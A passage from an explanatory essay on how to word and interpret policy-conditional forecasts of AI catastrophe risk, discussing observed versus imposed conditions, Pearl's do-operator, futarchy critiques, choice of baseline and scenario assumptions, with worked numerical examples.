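Whether the institute's wording was too narrow depends on why someone wants the answer. Blocking a model before release prevents any public misuse, while an order three days after launch leaves time for some, so a reader interested in the power to block releases would want the June order excluded. Some of the panel had predicted a late date because they thought governments usually regulate a model's use rather than its release. The June order fits their reasoning, so counting it would have penalised them for being right. But for a reader who wants to know whether governments will act against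 models they consider dangerous, excluding the order leaves out the year's best evidence.

Gil calls a question misaligned when its wording is clear but departs from what the asker cares about. One example is a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it. The exchange settled the contract as though there had been no launch, and people who had correctly predicted the launch lost money. Gil suggests letting a trusted arbiter judge a question by its intent where precise wording is likely to go wrong, or asking several precise questions that each capture part of what matters. The second option is safer for comparing answers, but it brings back the problem of fatigue.

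In a policy-conditional risk question, a near miss also distorts the baseline. If the condition is one exact licensing law, then "without the policy" includes every future with a slightly different licensing law. Take the forecaster from the previous example, who gives the exact law a 1% chance and other licensing laws 19%. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 3% under any of these laws and 5% with no licensing at all. The risk without the exact law is then

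(0.19 × 3% + 0.80 × 5%) / 0.99 = 4.6%

In the survey results, the law would appear to lower the risk by 1.6 points, although licensing lowers it by 2. Specifying the law more precisely has made the "without" case vaguer, because that case now includes worlds with other licensing laws. The remedy is to describe the second world separately, as one with no licensing law of any kind, instead of asking what happens if the first description is false.

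### Forecasts that nobody can score

Metaculus has to settle its conditional questions, so its rules show how far a forecast conditional on a policy can work like a contract. A "conditional pair" on the site joins two existing yes-or-no questions. Forecasters give one probability that the second will resolve "yes" if the first resolves "yes", and another if the first resolves "no". Once the first question resolves, Metaculus annuls the branch whose condition turned out to be false, and nobody receives a score for it. Annulment differs from an "ambiguous" resolution, which the site uses when it is unclear what happened. A branch can be annulled even when the facts are clear, because its condition was not met.

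In one such pair, 11 forecasters considered whether the US and China would sign an AI treaty. They put the chance at 1% if the US banned TikTok or forced its sale, and at 5% if it did neither. Metaculus resolved the TikTok question "yes" and, since there was no treaty, scored the 1% forecast against a "no". It annulled the 5% forecast. The pair implied that a treaty was four percentage points less likely if the US acted against TikTok, but no event could confirm or refute that difference.

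Even the surviving branch gives little evidence of which forecast was better. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. If the outcome is "no", a forecast of 1% scores 0.01² = 0.0001 and a forecast of 5% scores 0.05² = 0.0025. Both are almost perfect on a scale where the worst score is 1, so a single result barely separates them. Catastrophe forecasts have the same problem, and a worse one if everyone dies. Gil mentions the worry that self-interested forecasters will ignore futures in which nobody is left to collect the reward.

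Annulment also weakens the incentive to think hard about unlikely policies. If a basic income has a 0.4% chance of being adopted, a forecast that assumes one has about a 1 in 250 chance of being scored. Karger and colleagues instead paid most respondents for their time and offered prizes for the best written reasoning, including ten of $500 for experts. These rewards didn't depend on Congress adopting the policy, so respondents could take an improbable one seriously.

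Contract-like wording is useful even when a forecast can't be resolved. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract partly for fairness, since a forecaster with a reasonable but different reading may get a bad score. It adds that such differences also make the forecasts less informative, which is just as true of a survey with no scores. Such a survey can leave out details that are needed only for resolution. For example, a question about an imaginary law needs to specify what inspectors may do, but not which newspaper or government department must confirm that the law exists.

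Annulment creates a more awkward problem for Abaluck's law, because the forecasts assume that a company's planned research continues. If the forecast probability of disaster is high enough, the regulator orders a pause, the research stops, and the condition is false. Only forecasts too low to trigger a pause would be tested. Abaluck therefore also wants to check the forecasting systems on more frequent events, such as model release dates, benchmark results and security incidents short of disaster. Success on these would show that a system can use a company's private information well. It would be weaker evidence that the system can tell a 1% risk of a million deaths from a 10% risk.

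## Learning that a policy passed versus imposing it

Suppose a survey fully describes the licensing law, including its threshold, its inspectors' powers and the day it takes effect. Two forecasters who agree about everything else can still answer differently because the survey doesn't explain why Congress passed the law. One infers that a frightening AI incident probably prompted Congress to act, and forecasts the risk in a world where that incident has just happened. The other forecasts the risk in today's world with the law added.

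A forecaster who infers that an incident led to the law is treating the law as an observed condition, which is evidence about the world that produced it. Adding the law to today's world instead treats it as an imposed condition, which provides no such evidence. Designers of survey experiments call the general problem a failure of information equivalence, and describing the law in more detail doesn't solve it.

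### An incident that makes a law likely

The choice between learning that a law passed and imposing it can reverse a survey's result. In a hypothetical example, an alarming AI incident has a probability of 0.3, and Congress passes the law with probability 0.8 after an incident and 0.1 otherwise. An incident also shows that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, so the risk of catastrophe is higher after one.

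| Incident | Law | Share of futures | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 6% |
| Yes | No | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 10% |
| No | Yes | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 1.2% |
| No | No | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 2% |

A forecaster who treats the law as observed compares the futures that have it with those that don't:

With the law: (0.24 × 6% + 0.07 × 1.2%) / 0.31 = 4.9%

Without the law: (0.06 × 10% + 0.63 × 2%) / 0.69 = 2.7%

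The law cuts the risk by 40% whether or not there has been an incident. But it appears to raise the risk by 2.2 percentage points, because an incident has occurred in 77% of the futures with the law and only 9% of those without it. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

A forecaster who treats the law as imposed keeps the chance of an incident at 0.3 in both cases:

With the law: 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 1.2% = 2.64%

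Without the law: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%

Imposing the law lowers the risk from 4.4% to 2.64%, a 40% reduction. Both pairs of numbers are correct, but they are useful to different people. An insurer who learns only that the law has passed should raise the estimated risk from 3.4%, the average over all futures, to 4.9%. A legislator deciding how to vote needs the 4.4% and 2.64% figures, and would oppose a useful law after reading the insurer's numbers.

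If half of a panel treats the law as observed and the other half treats it as imposed, the average answers are 3.8% with the law and 3.5% without it. A reader would conclude that licensing has almost no effect on the risk, which nobody on the panel believes.

News that a policy passed can also make the policy look more effective than it is. A government that licenses frontier developers may be unusually competent, and may also fund safety research and cooperate with its rivals. In observed forecasts, the benefits of good government would then appear to be effects of the law.

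### Pearl's do-operator

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for imposing a condition. P(harm | policy) is the risk of harm when we learn that the policy passed, and P(harm | do(policy)) is the risk when someone imposes it. *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) says the do-operator represents a "minimally invasive intervention" that sets one variable and leaves all other relationships unaltered.

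The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill. The gas level and the igniter normally determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Anyone who sees a high flame can infer that the gas is on. But if someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the flame is no longer evidence about the gas, although it still cooks the meat. Modeling this intervention means replacing the equation that normally sets the flame with a fixed value and keeping the other equations. In the incident example, it means deleting the incident's influence on Congress but keeping the effects of both the incident and the law on the risk of catastrophe.

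A brief description of a policy can cover several versions of it, and respondents weight those versions according to the politics that would produce the law. Imposing the law by intervention removes those politics, and with them the basis for the weights. One logic of interventions described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy handles conditions that cover several cases by requiring a conclusion to hold in all of them. If a strict law implies a 1% risk and a weak one 4%, a forecaster can't give a single probability that holds in both cases. An imposed condition therefore has to name the version of the policy, or at least specify who chooses it.

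Some conditions describe a state of the world that no single action produces, such as "AI companies test every model thoroughly". In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Pearl describes a similar dispute in epidemiology. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman objected that the effect of obesity on mortality has no clear meaning, and that researchers should study things people can change, such as soda consumption. Pearl replies that the effect of such a state is still useful to know, because it limits what any action can achieve by changing that state. For example, if smoking had no effect on cancer, cigarette taxes could not reduce cancer by reducing smoking.

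Likewise, if forecasters think that thorough testing of every model would barely reduce the risk, they should also expect that no testing law would reduce it much through testing, however strictly the authorities enforce it. Any larger benefit would have to come from a side effect, such as slower development. Asking about a state of the world can therefore help rule out policies, but it is less useful for choosing between two bills, which may produce very different amounts of testing.

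### Lewis and the nearest world

The philosopher David Lewis drew a similar distinction when studying sentences of the form "if it were that A, then it would be that C". Roughly, such a sentence is true if C holds in the worlds most similar to the actual one where A holds. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) discussed two friends, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help.

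Lewis called the reasoning from Jim's request to the absence of a quarrel "back-tracking". He thought people can be talked into it but soon return to their usual habit of holding the past fixed. A survey about AI policy can cause the same switch. A respondent may hold the past fixed when asked what would happen if Congress passed a licensing law next month. They may start to back-track if the next question mentions how unlikely the law is, because people look for explanations of unlikely events.

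Holding the past fixed also requires deciding when history starts to differ. Lewis considered a method for ordinary cases that keeps actual history until shortly before the supposed event, allows a brief transition, and then lets events unfold under the actual laws of nature. Without the transition, a match lying a foot from the striking surface would have to cross that distance instantly to be struck.

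Supposing that a licensing law passed requires a much longer transition from actual history than supposing that a match was struck. For a statute to be in force on 1 January 2030, somebody has to draft it, Congress has to pass it, and an office has to hire staff, so history might have to change in 2028. Lewis thought a transition might go many ways, with no definite fact about which one would occur. An AI incident could easily be part of the transition, and one respondent may include it while another leaves it out. If history changes later, there is less time for an incident, but the sudden appearance of a working licensing office is harder to believe.

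Lewis didn't accept the recipe as a general theory, partly because it works only for suppositions about a particular time. It can't handle "if kangaroos had no tails", for example. It can't handle "if frontier AI developers must be licensed" either, because without a date nobody can work out how much of the past to keep.

### The 2023 workshop

Metaculus's 2023 workshop with the Future of Life Institute included questions on both links in the incident example, from incident to policy and from policy to later events. Metaculus reported these median forecasts from a group of about 20 people.

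| Forecast | Condition | If it holds | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US limits the computing power used in training runs by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 30% | 10% |
| AI agents improve themselves | API restrictions | 67% | 90% |
| AI agents improve themselves | API restrictions and export controls on models | 60% | 90% |

The restrictions would stop language models from calling their own APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses them. Such calls might let agents built on the models improve the software that runs them. The export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to release the weights of a model above a certain level of capability.

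To count as a "moderate catastrophe", an event needed only to prompt a public statement of concern from a senior official, such as a foreign minister, in a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Participants gave such an event an 80% chance by 2030, compared with 2% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. Many argued that such a warning could win support for policies that had seemed politically impossible.

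In their forecasts, limits on computing power were three times as likely after a moderate catastrophe as without one, so learning that the US had adopted such limits should triple the odds that a moderate catastrophe had occurred. A forecaster who had put the probability of that catastrophe at 50% would raise it to 75%. In the invented example, learning that the policy passed multiplies the odds by eight.

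Metaculus concluded that raising the chance of API restrictions could have a large impact if self-improving agents are a serious worry. That treats the whole gap between 90% and 67% as an effect of the restrictions. But the participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027, and a 5% chance to API restrictions and export controls together. In five of every seven futures with API restrictions, then, the export controls exist too. If all these numbers came from one consistent forecaster, the chance of self-improvement under API restrictions alone, x, would satisfy

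(5 × 60% + 2 × x) / 7 = 67%

which gives x = 84.5%. API restrictions without export controls would then lower the chance by about 5 points instead of 23. The estimate is fragile, since changing the 5% to 4% would give 76%, and medians from different people need not fit together. Still, a forecaster who observes one restriction has good reason to expect the other, and the 23 points probably include some of the other's effect. With five or six answers per question, a single person who switched between observing and imposing a policy could also move the median.

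### The dispute over conditional markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of government, called futarchy, based on the hope that people betting their own money would work out the effect of a policy more carefully. Traders would bet on some measure of national welfare in two markets, one that counts only if the government adopts a policy and another that counts only if it doesn't. The government would adopt the policy if traders expected welfare to be higher with it. Traders in the market whose condition proves false would get their money back, as with annulment on Metaculus.

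The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that such markets reveal P(A|B) when a decision requires P(A|do(B)). One example is a market on nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of American and Russian forces shooting at each other, and also that a president who gave such an order might be in the mood for other dangerous moves. The price would reflect both, and a trader who ignored the president's mood would lose money to those who didn't.

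Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily help, as Dynomight shows with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The coin with the higher price when trading ends is tossed, and its contracts pay $1 for heads. Coin A is the better choice on present knowledge, but a trader should pay more for coin B if others may find out which way it lands before trading ends. If it always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay, but if it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

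Hanson had long known about the problem, and the slides for his talk *Conditional Markets* list "decision selection bias" among the potential problems. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), a reply to Dynomight, he accepts that the coin prices are biased but attributes the bias to decisions based on information that appears after traders set the price. He proposes letting people with inside knowledge trade and announcing the time of the decision just beforehand. If the timing is uncertain, he would run a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as an option.

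An experiment partly supports both Dynomight and Hanson. Bolton Bailey ran the coin market with real traders and revealed coin B's nature 24 hours before the close. As Dynomight had predicted, traders bid coin B far above coin A, although everyone knew A had the better chance of heads. But by the close, the prices reflected the coins' true chances, as Hanson's account would suggest. Dynomight then described a version in which the market could close on any day, with or without the revelation, so the bias would last until the end.

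Another critique, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that the bias would remain even if the market made every decision. In its bailout example, which closely resembles the incident example, a stimulus package may help in a recession. But if traders believe that markets approve stimulus only when a recession is coming, approval becomes bad news and the price conditional on approval falls. The essay's real-world evidence is thin. Ford once ran conditional markets on possible car features, and traders were too optimistic about the unpopular ones. They may have assumed that Ford would test a feature with customers only if it had some merit, but Ford had also changed how it settled some of these markets, which could explain the result too.

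A commenter on Dynomight's post offered a narrower defence of futarchy. A trader whose own bid pushes an option into first place can't assume that somebody else has discovered it is good, and will lose money if it is bad. Markets might therefore misprice unlikely options and still choose the best one. This would be little help to someone designing an AI survey, because no respondent's answer causes Congress to pass a law. Readers of the survey also want to know how much a law would reduce the risk, often when the law is unlikely to pass.

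Hanson's remedies don't work for such surveys either. Forecasters in 2026 who consider a law that might pass in 2029 can't know what legislators will have learned by then. That information arrives after the forecast but before the decision, which is the sequence Hanson warns against. So even if he is right that futarchy can avoid the bias, a long-range question about AI policy is prone to it unless the wording prevents it.

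### Imposing a policy on paper

The simplest wording makes the law's passage a surprise: "Congress unexpectedly passes the law next month, for reasons unrelated to any recent event in AI." Respondents who accept this should leave the chance of an incident at 30% and answer 2.64%. This wording adds only one sentence to the question, but respondents have to believe that Congress would regulate a major industry for no apparent reason.

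An incident can also change how well the law works, because it might bring the money and public support that enforcement needs. Suppose that without an incident nobody funds the inspectors, and the law cuts the risk by only 10%, from 2% to 1.8%. The risk if the law is imposed is then 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 1.8% = 3.06%. A respondent who expects this lack of funding will answer 3.06%, while one who pictures a well-funded law will answer 2.64%. The question therefore has to specify enforcement separately, even though a well-enforced law that nobody demanded is even harder to imagine.

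Describing the world just before adoption avoids the mysterious Congress. Respondents give the risk with and without the law after an incident, and again without an incident. The researcher then combines the answers:

P(harm | do(policy)) = sum over states of P(state) × P(harm | policy, state)

Karger and colleagues did part of this in their economic survey by asking for each policy's effects under different speeds of AI progress. Otherwise an economist might have reasoned that Congress would adopt a basic income only if AI had already destroyed millions of jobs. The separate answers are also useful to a legislator, who usually knows whether an incident has happened and can see that the law is worth 4 percentage points after one but only 0.8 points otherwise.

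The formula works only if the states include everything that affects both the adoption of the law and the risk. Besides the incident, they might need to include public opinion, the government's competence and the capabilities of the latest models. If each of these four facts has two possible values, there are 16 states and 32 forecasts for a single law. Even then, legislators may act on secret intelligence that no respondent could list. The facts must also date from before adoption. If the law itself prevents incidents, a question that specifies whether an incident happens after adoption will hide that benefit. And the more completely a question describes the world before the vote, the harder it is to explain why Congress passed the law in one case and rejected it in the other.

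Under random assignment, a policy passes because a lottery chose it. Random assignment is also the standard remedy in the theory of decision markets. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), a rule that always picks the option with the best forecast doesn't always reward honest forecasts, whereas a rule with some randomness can. However, the decision-maker must then sometimes choose an option that forecasters consider worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains.

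Governments would tolerate very little randomness, and a little doesn't help much. Suppose a coin toss settled 5% of decisions in the incident example and ordinary politics settled the rest. The observed risk would be 4.7% with the law and 2.8% without it, almost the same as before. The coin would have to settle more than half of all decisions before the law looked helpful.

Counting only the decisions made by coin toss would give the correct 2.64% and 4.4%, but *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* points out that this makes manipulation cheap. If 1% of markets count, and officials usually follow the higher price in the rest, a poor contractor that props up its own price would lose money on the bets in only 0.5% of cases and win the contract in about 79%. A survey respondent who wants a law to pass can exaggerate its benefits without losing anything.

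A survey can ask respondents to imagine the lottery, with wording such as "A random draw decides whether the bill becomes law." The law's passage then no longer suggests that an incident happened, but respondents may expect companies to defy a law chosen by lot, or a court to strike it down. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a milder form of randomness, in which a government randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it was going to adopt. He thinks this would do much less harm than adopting changes the government didn't want.

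Random rejection suggests a more believable question. Congress is about to pass the bill, and in one case it does, while in the other the bill fails by a single vote because a supporter is stuck at an airport. Both worlds then have the same history almost up to the vote, much as in Lewis's recipe. Since these are all futures in which Congress wanted the law, the risk with it is the observed 4.9%, but the risk without it is

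(0.24 × 10% + 0.07 × 2%) / 0.31 = 8.2%

The law still reduces the risk by 40%, but that is now 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.76 points when someone imposes it on an average future. The larger figure suits a legislator who has a popular bill and no other information about what prompted it. It would mislead a campaigner who hopes to pass the same law before any incident, when it would reduce the risk by only 0.8 points. The question would also have to rule out a second vote the following week, after the missing supporter has landed.

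## What the world without the policy contains

If a licensing bill fails by one vote, Congress may pass a weaker bill that requires testing. AI companies may tighten their own safeguards, or nobody may do anything. "Without licensing" describes all of these futures, and the effect of the law depends on which of them a forecaster compares it with.

Researchers have four main baselines to choose from, and an invented example shows how much they can differ. A forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% with a licensing law, 4% with a testing law instead, 5% if Congress passes no AI law but companies keep improving their safeguards, and 6% if today's laws and company practices never change. The forecaster gives licensing a 40% chance of passing and, if it fails, gives a testing law a 50% chance.

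| Baseline | What it contains | Risk | Reduction from licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Today's laws and company practices | 6% | 3 points |
| None of a listed set | No licensing or testing law, but better company safeguards | 5% | 2 points |
| Expected course without this law | An even chance of a testing law | 4.5% | 1.5 points |
| Unconditional estimate | Everything the forecaster expects, including a 40% chance of licensing | 3.9% | 0.9 points |

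The forecaster holds the same beliefs in every row. A campaigner for licensing could truthfully quote the 3 points, and an opponent the 0.9.

### Policies frozen as they are

A frozen baseline suits a warning because it describes what happens if nobody does anything more. Respondents also don't have to predict politics. The "business as usual" scenario of Saeri and colleagues is one example. The reduction in risk measured against such a baseline is the total benefit of further action. That figure would be too large for a legislator choosing between two bills, since the alternative to either bill may not be inaction.

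Freezing policy also requires a decision about laws that are already due to change. Suppose a tax cut worth $100 billion a year expires next year, and a bill would make it permanent. The bill costs $100 billion a year compared with the law as written, under which the cut expires, but nothing compared with the taxes people pay now. Likewise, a bill to renew a temporary licensing law would reduce the risk compared with a baseline in which the old law lapses, but have no effect compared with one that keeps it.

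A law may also have passed but not yet taken effect. In the ninth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, some panel members expected the first restriction on an AI release to come from powers under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which were to take effect that August. "AI policy as of 1 June 2026" would include those powers if it means the laws enacted by that date, but not if it means the powers officials could use on that date.

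A frozen baseline becomes harder to believe as the horizon gets longer. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The experts thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly 31% by that year. A respondent who freezes policy until 2050 therefore has to imagine a world where an AI disaster probably happens and governments don't change policy in response. Some respondents will do this, while others will include the laws they would expect after a disaster without saying so. The problem would be much smaller for a baseline frozen only until 2028.

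### The expected course without this law

A legislator about to vote on a bill needs to know what will happen if it fails. The baseline for that decision is whatever governments and companies would do without the bill, including how they would respond to later accidents. Using this baseline gives the effect most relevant to the vote, but each respondent has to forecast politics, so two people who agree about AI can disagree about the baseline.

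The forecast also has to assume that the bill has failed. In the example, a testing law has a 50% chance of passing if licensing fails and no chance if licensing passes, so its overall chance is 0.6 × 50% = 30%. A respondent who used the 30% would put the baseline at 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 5% = 4.7%, but the correct figure, using the 50%, is 4.5%. The gap would be larger if the failure of licensing raised the testing law's chance by more, or if licensing were more likely to pass.

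Economists would call the testing law a substitute for licensing, because it removes some of the risk that licensing would have removed. Licensing lowers the risk by 2 points compared with a world with no AI law, but by only 1 point compared with a world with compulsory testing. Two respondents who expect different substitutes will therefore report different effects, even if they agree on the risk under every combination of laws.

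Company safeguards can also substitute for government policy. According to the institute, panel members who expected late government restrictions on AI releases argued that voluntary restraint by the industry takes the place of state action. Those who expected an early restriction, however, cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as evidence that AI had already become dangerous enough for governments to step in.

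If the late group is right about restraint, a licensing law would change little at companies that would have held back a dangerous model anyway. Most of its effect would come from developers that would have released one, and from years when commercial pressure would have led a careful company to do the same. If forecasters are told to assume that "companies keep their current safeguards", they have to ignore that second possibility, so the law looks less useful.

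Companies may also restrain themselves to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. In that case, their safeguards depend partly on the chance of a law. "Congress rejects the bill but may vote again next year" would then describe a safer world than "Congress bars itself from regulating AI for ten years", although neither contains a licensing law. A survey designer who wants forecasters to assume an ordinary defeat should specify that Congress can still pass a law later.

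Some people on the panel expected warning events to bring protective mandates before any catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. In their view, strong regulation is coming anyway, though perhaps late, so passing a licensing law now mainly brings the protection forward. Someone who expects governments to ignore the warnings would attribute a much larger effect to the same law. Researchers can find out which view a respondent holds by asking for the probability of each likely substitute if the bill fails, and the risk under each. With one possible substitute, that takes three extra numbers.

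### None of a listed set

Karger and colleagues used this baseline for their six economic policies, which gave every policy the same starting point. If the baseline for retraining had included some chance of a job guarantee, and the baseline for the job guarantee had included some chance of retraining, readers could not have compared the two policies' effects directly.

A list of policies settles only what respondents assume about the policies it names. They fill in everything else with their own expectations, including state programmes, immigration rules and any policies left off the list. For AI risk, if the list named licensing and compulsory testing but omitted liability for developers, some respondents would imagine lawsuits large enough to change how companies behave.

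The deadline matters too, because a baseline with no basic income by the end of 2026 can contain one in 2035. Some respondents thought that rapid AI progress would make a basic income inevitable. When they forecast its effect on the labour force in 2050, they were probably comparing two worlds that both had a basic income by then, one of which had adopted it years earlier. A small effect would then mean that the early start mattered little, and would be almost no evidence about whether the payments keep people out of work. A respondent who expected no basic income before 2050 would have compared payments with no payments. Adding "and adopts no similar policy before 2050" to the baseline would have made both kinds of respondent compare payments with no payments.

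### The unconditional estimate

An unconditional estimate is tempting as a baseline because many surveys have already collected the overall probability of harm. A researcher could ask a single new question, about the risk with the policy, and subtract the old answer. As the example of 100 futures showed, this understates the effect. The size of the error depends on the chance that the policy will exist. If that chance is q, then

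P(harm) = q × P(harm | policy) + (1 − q) × P(harm | no policy)

Subtracting this from P(harm | policy) gives

P(harm | policy) − P(harm) = (1 − q) × [P(harm | policy) − P(harm | no policy)]

The term in square brackets is the full difference between the worlds with and without the policy. The researcher observes only a fraction 1 − q of that difference, so at q = 0.5 they miss half the effect.

The LEAP forecasts show that q can be large for AI policy. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030. Suppose such a restriction lowers the risk of some harm from 5% to 3%.

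| Restriction by | Chance (q) | Unconditional risk | Apparent reduction | Share of the true 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 4.5% | 1.5 points | 75% |
| 2030 | 50% | 4% | 1 point | 50% |
| 2034 | 75% | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 25% |

The same arithmetic applies to reusing the panel's forecasts of catastrophe, which ran as far as 2100. Respondents were not told to assume that governments would never restrict a release, so if they were consistent, most of the futures they considered for 2050 included at least one restriction. Researchers who later asked about catastrophe "if governments restrict AI releases" and compared the answers with these forecasts would find almost no effect, however well restrictions worked.

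The error can also make forecasters appear to disagree about a policy's effect when they disagree only about whether it will be adopted. Suppose two forecasters both expect a restriction to cut the risk from 5% to 3%, but one gives it a 25% chance of being adopted and the other 75%. Their unconditional estimates of the risk are then 4.5% and 3.5%. Measured from those estimates, the first appears to expect a reduction of 1.5 percentage points and the second 0.5.

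Using the unconditional forecast in place of the forecast without the policy makes little difference when the policy is unlikely. Economists gave the six policies chances of between 0.4% and 15%, so the substitution would have understated any effect by at most 15%. The Manhattan Project for AI would have appeared to add about 0.26 percentage points to annual growth instead of 0.3. Karger and colleagues collected both baselines in their survey, and the median economist's forecasts for 2030 were the same in each, with growth at 2.5% and labour force participation at 61%.

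A researcher who has already collected unconditional estimates might try to correct them by asking for q as well and solving for the missing probability:

P(harm | no policy) = [P(harm) − q × P(harm | policy)] / (1 − q)

The risk without a policy can be calculated from the unconditional risk, the risk with the policy and the policy's probability, but the calculation magnifies rounding errors when the policy is likely. If a law has a 90% chance of passing, and the risk is 3% with it and 5% without it, the unconditional risk is 3.2%. A respondent who rounds that down to 3% seems to think the law has no effect on the risk, while one who rounds it up to 3.5% seems to put the risk without the law at 8%. Asking directly for the risk without the law is safer.

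The correction also doesn't give the effect of imposing a law. In the earlier example of an AI incident that makes a licensing law more likely, imposing the law cuts the risk by 1.76 points, from 4.4% to 2.64%. The unconditional risk is 3.38%, and the law has a 31% chance of passing. Subtracting 2.64% from 3.38% gives 0.74 points, and dividing that by 0.69, the chance that the law doesn't pass, gives only 1.08 points. Congress mostly passes the law after an incident, when the law prevents the most harm, so the unconditional estimate already includes 58% of the law's benefit even though only 31% of futures have the law.

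An unconditional estimate can also go out of date while the policy stays the same. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert in the biorisk study put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. Experts didn't expect the capabilities in the study until at least 2030, but *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that research with SecureBio indicated that models already had some of them. If those include the capabilities behind the 1.5% estimate, the experts' answers imply that the risk today is about five times 0.3%, so the old figure is a poor baseline for any new safeguard.

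The unconditional estimate is still the right number for an insurer, or anyone else who has to plan for whatever Congress does. It also provides a check, because a consistent respondent's unconditional estimate must lie between their estimates with and without the policy. Karger and colleagues applied this check to their three scenarios for AI progress. They dropped a respondent's forecasts for an outcome if the overall forecast fell outside the range of the three scenario forecasts and the respondent didn't revise it.

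### Holding AI progress fixed

Respondents must assume how fast AI will advance with and without the policy, and many surveys specify this for them. The LEAP panel gave forecasts for AI-related catastrophes that kill over a tenth of humanity within five years, under different scenarios for progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's forecasts were as follows.

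| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Telling respondents to assume the same scenario when they judge a policy therefore removes a large source of noise, because their estimates of the policy's effect no longer depend on their own guesses about how fast AI will progress.

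It also removes any effect that the policy has on that speed. A licensing law might delay large training runs, and for some of its supporters that would be the point. Suppose that the law cuts the risk by a tenth in either scenario, and also lowers the chance of rapid progress from 40% to 25%, with slow progress as the only alternative. Using the experts' figures for 2100,

Without the law: 0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 2% = 5.2%

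With the law: 0.25 × 9% + 0.75 × 1.8% = 3.6%

The law reduces the risk by 1.6 points. A survey that held the pace of AI progress fixed would find a reduction of 1 point under rapid progress and 0.2 points under slow progress. Weighted by the chance of each pace without the law, the average reduction is 0.52 points, about a third of the total. In such a survey, a law that worked only by slowing AI down would seem to have no effect.

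The calculation assumes that moving the world from rapid to slow progress would lower the risk from 10% to 2%. The panel's written reasons give this some support, since optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. But respondents are imagining that they observe a scenario, so they may also infer that a world with rapid progress has weaker governments or fiercer competition between companies. Slowing AI by law would not necessarily change those. Karger and colleagues similarly expect their economic scenarios to differ in more than AI capabilities. And a law that delayed rapid progress from 2030 to 2033 would put the world in a slower scenario for 2030 but might do little to the risk by 2100.

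A policy can also speed AI up. Respondents to the economic survey gave the chance of each progress scenario, then gave it again assuming that the United States had started the Manhattan Project for AI. The difference between the two sets of answers shows how much they expected the project to accelerate AI. Without that assumption, economists put the chance of rapid progress at 14% on average and of moderate progress at 47%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the LEAP figures for 2100 hold, each 10 percentage points of probability that a policy moves from slow to rapid progress adds 0.8 points to the risk of catastrophe. If a question about the project's dangers assumes rapid progress, the answers will leave out the risk that the project adds by speeding AI up.

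The growth forecasts may show the same problem. The median economist expected the project to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth overall but only 0.2 in the rapid scenario. One economist said that the project would raise growth by making rapid progress more likely, a benefit that disappears once the question assumes such progress. Another expected public money to have diminishing returns if AI was already advancing rapidly, which could also explain the drop. The two medians aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

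Karger and colleagues asked for revised scenario probabilities only for the Manhattan Project, although a tax on computing might also affect the pace of AI. Several economists thought the tax would slow automation. The median economist expected it to have no effect on growth in the rapid scenario, but that forecast applies only if rapid progress happens despite the tax.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that even the panel's slow scenario contains disputed predictions, including one about household robots. The scenario describes 2030, but a Metaculus forecast for a comparable robot, though under more detailed criteria, pointed to mid-2032. Someone who expects slower progress than the slow scenario describes has no option in the survey that matches their beliefs.

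A survey can keep the scenarios and still capture a policy's effect on speed. Respondents estimate the chance of each scenario and the risk within it, both with and without the policy. With three scenarios, each policy requires ten numbers, since the third chance follows from the other two. The researcher can then report how much of the effect comes from a change of pace and how much from greater safety at the same pace. A legislator who wants safer AI but not slower AI would need to know both.

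### Counterfactuals inside the outcome

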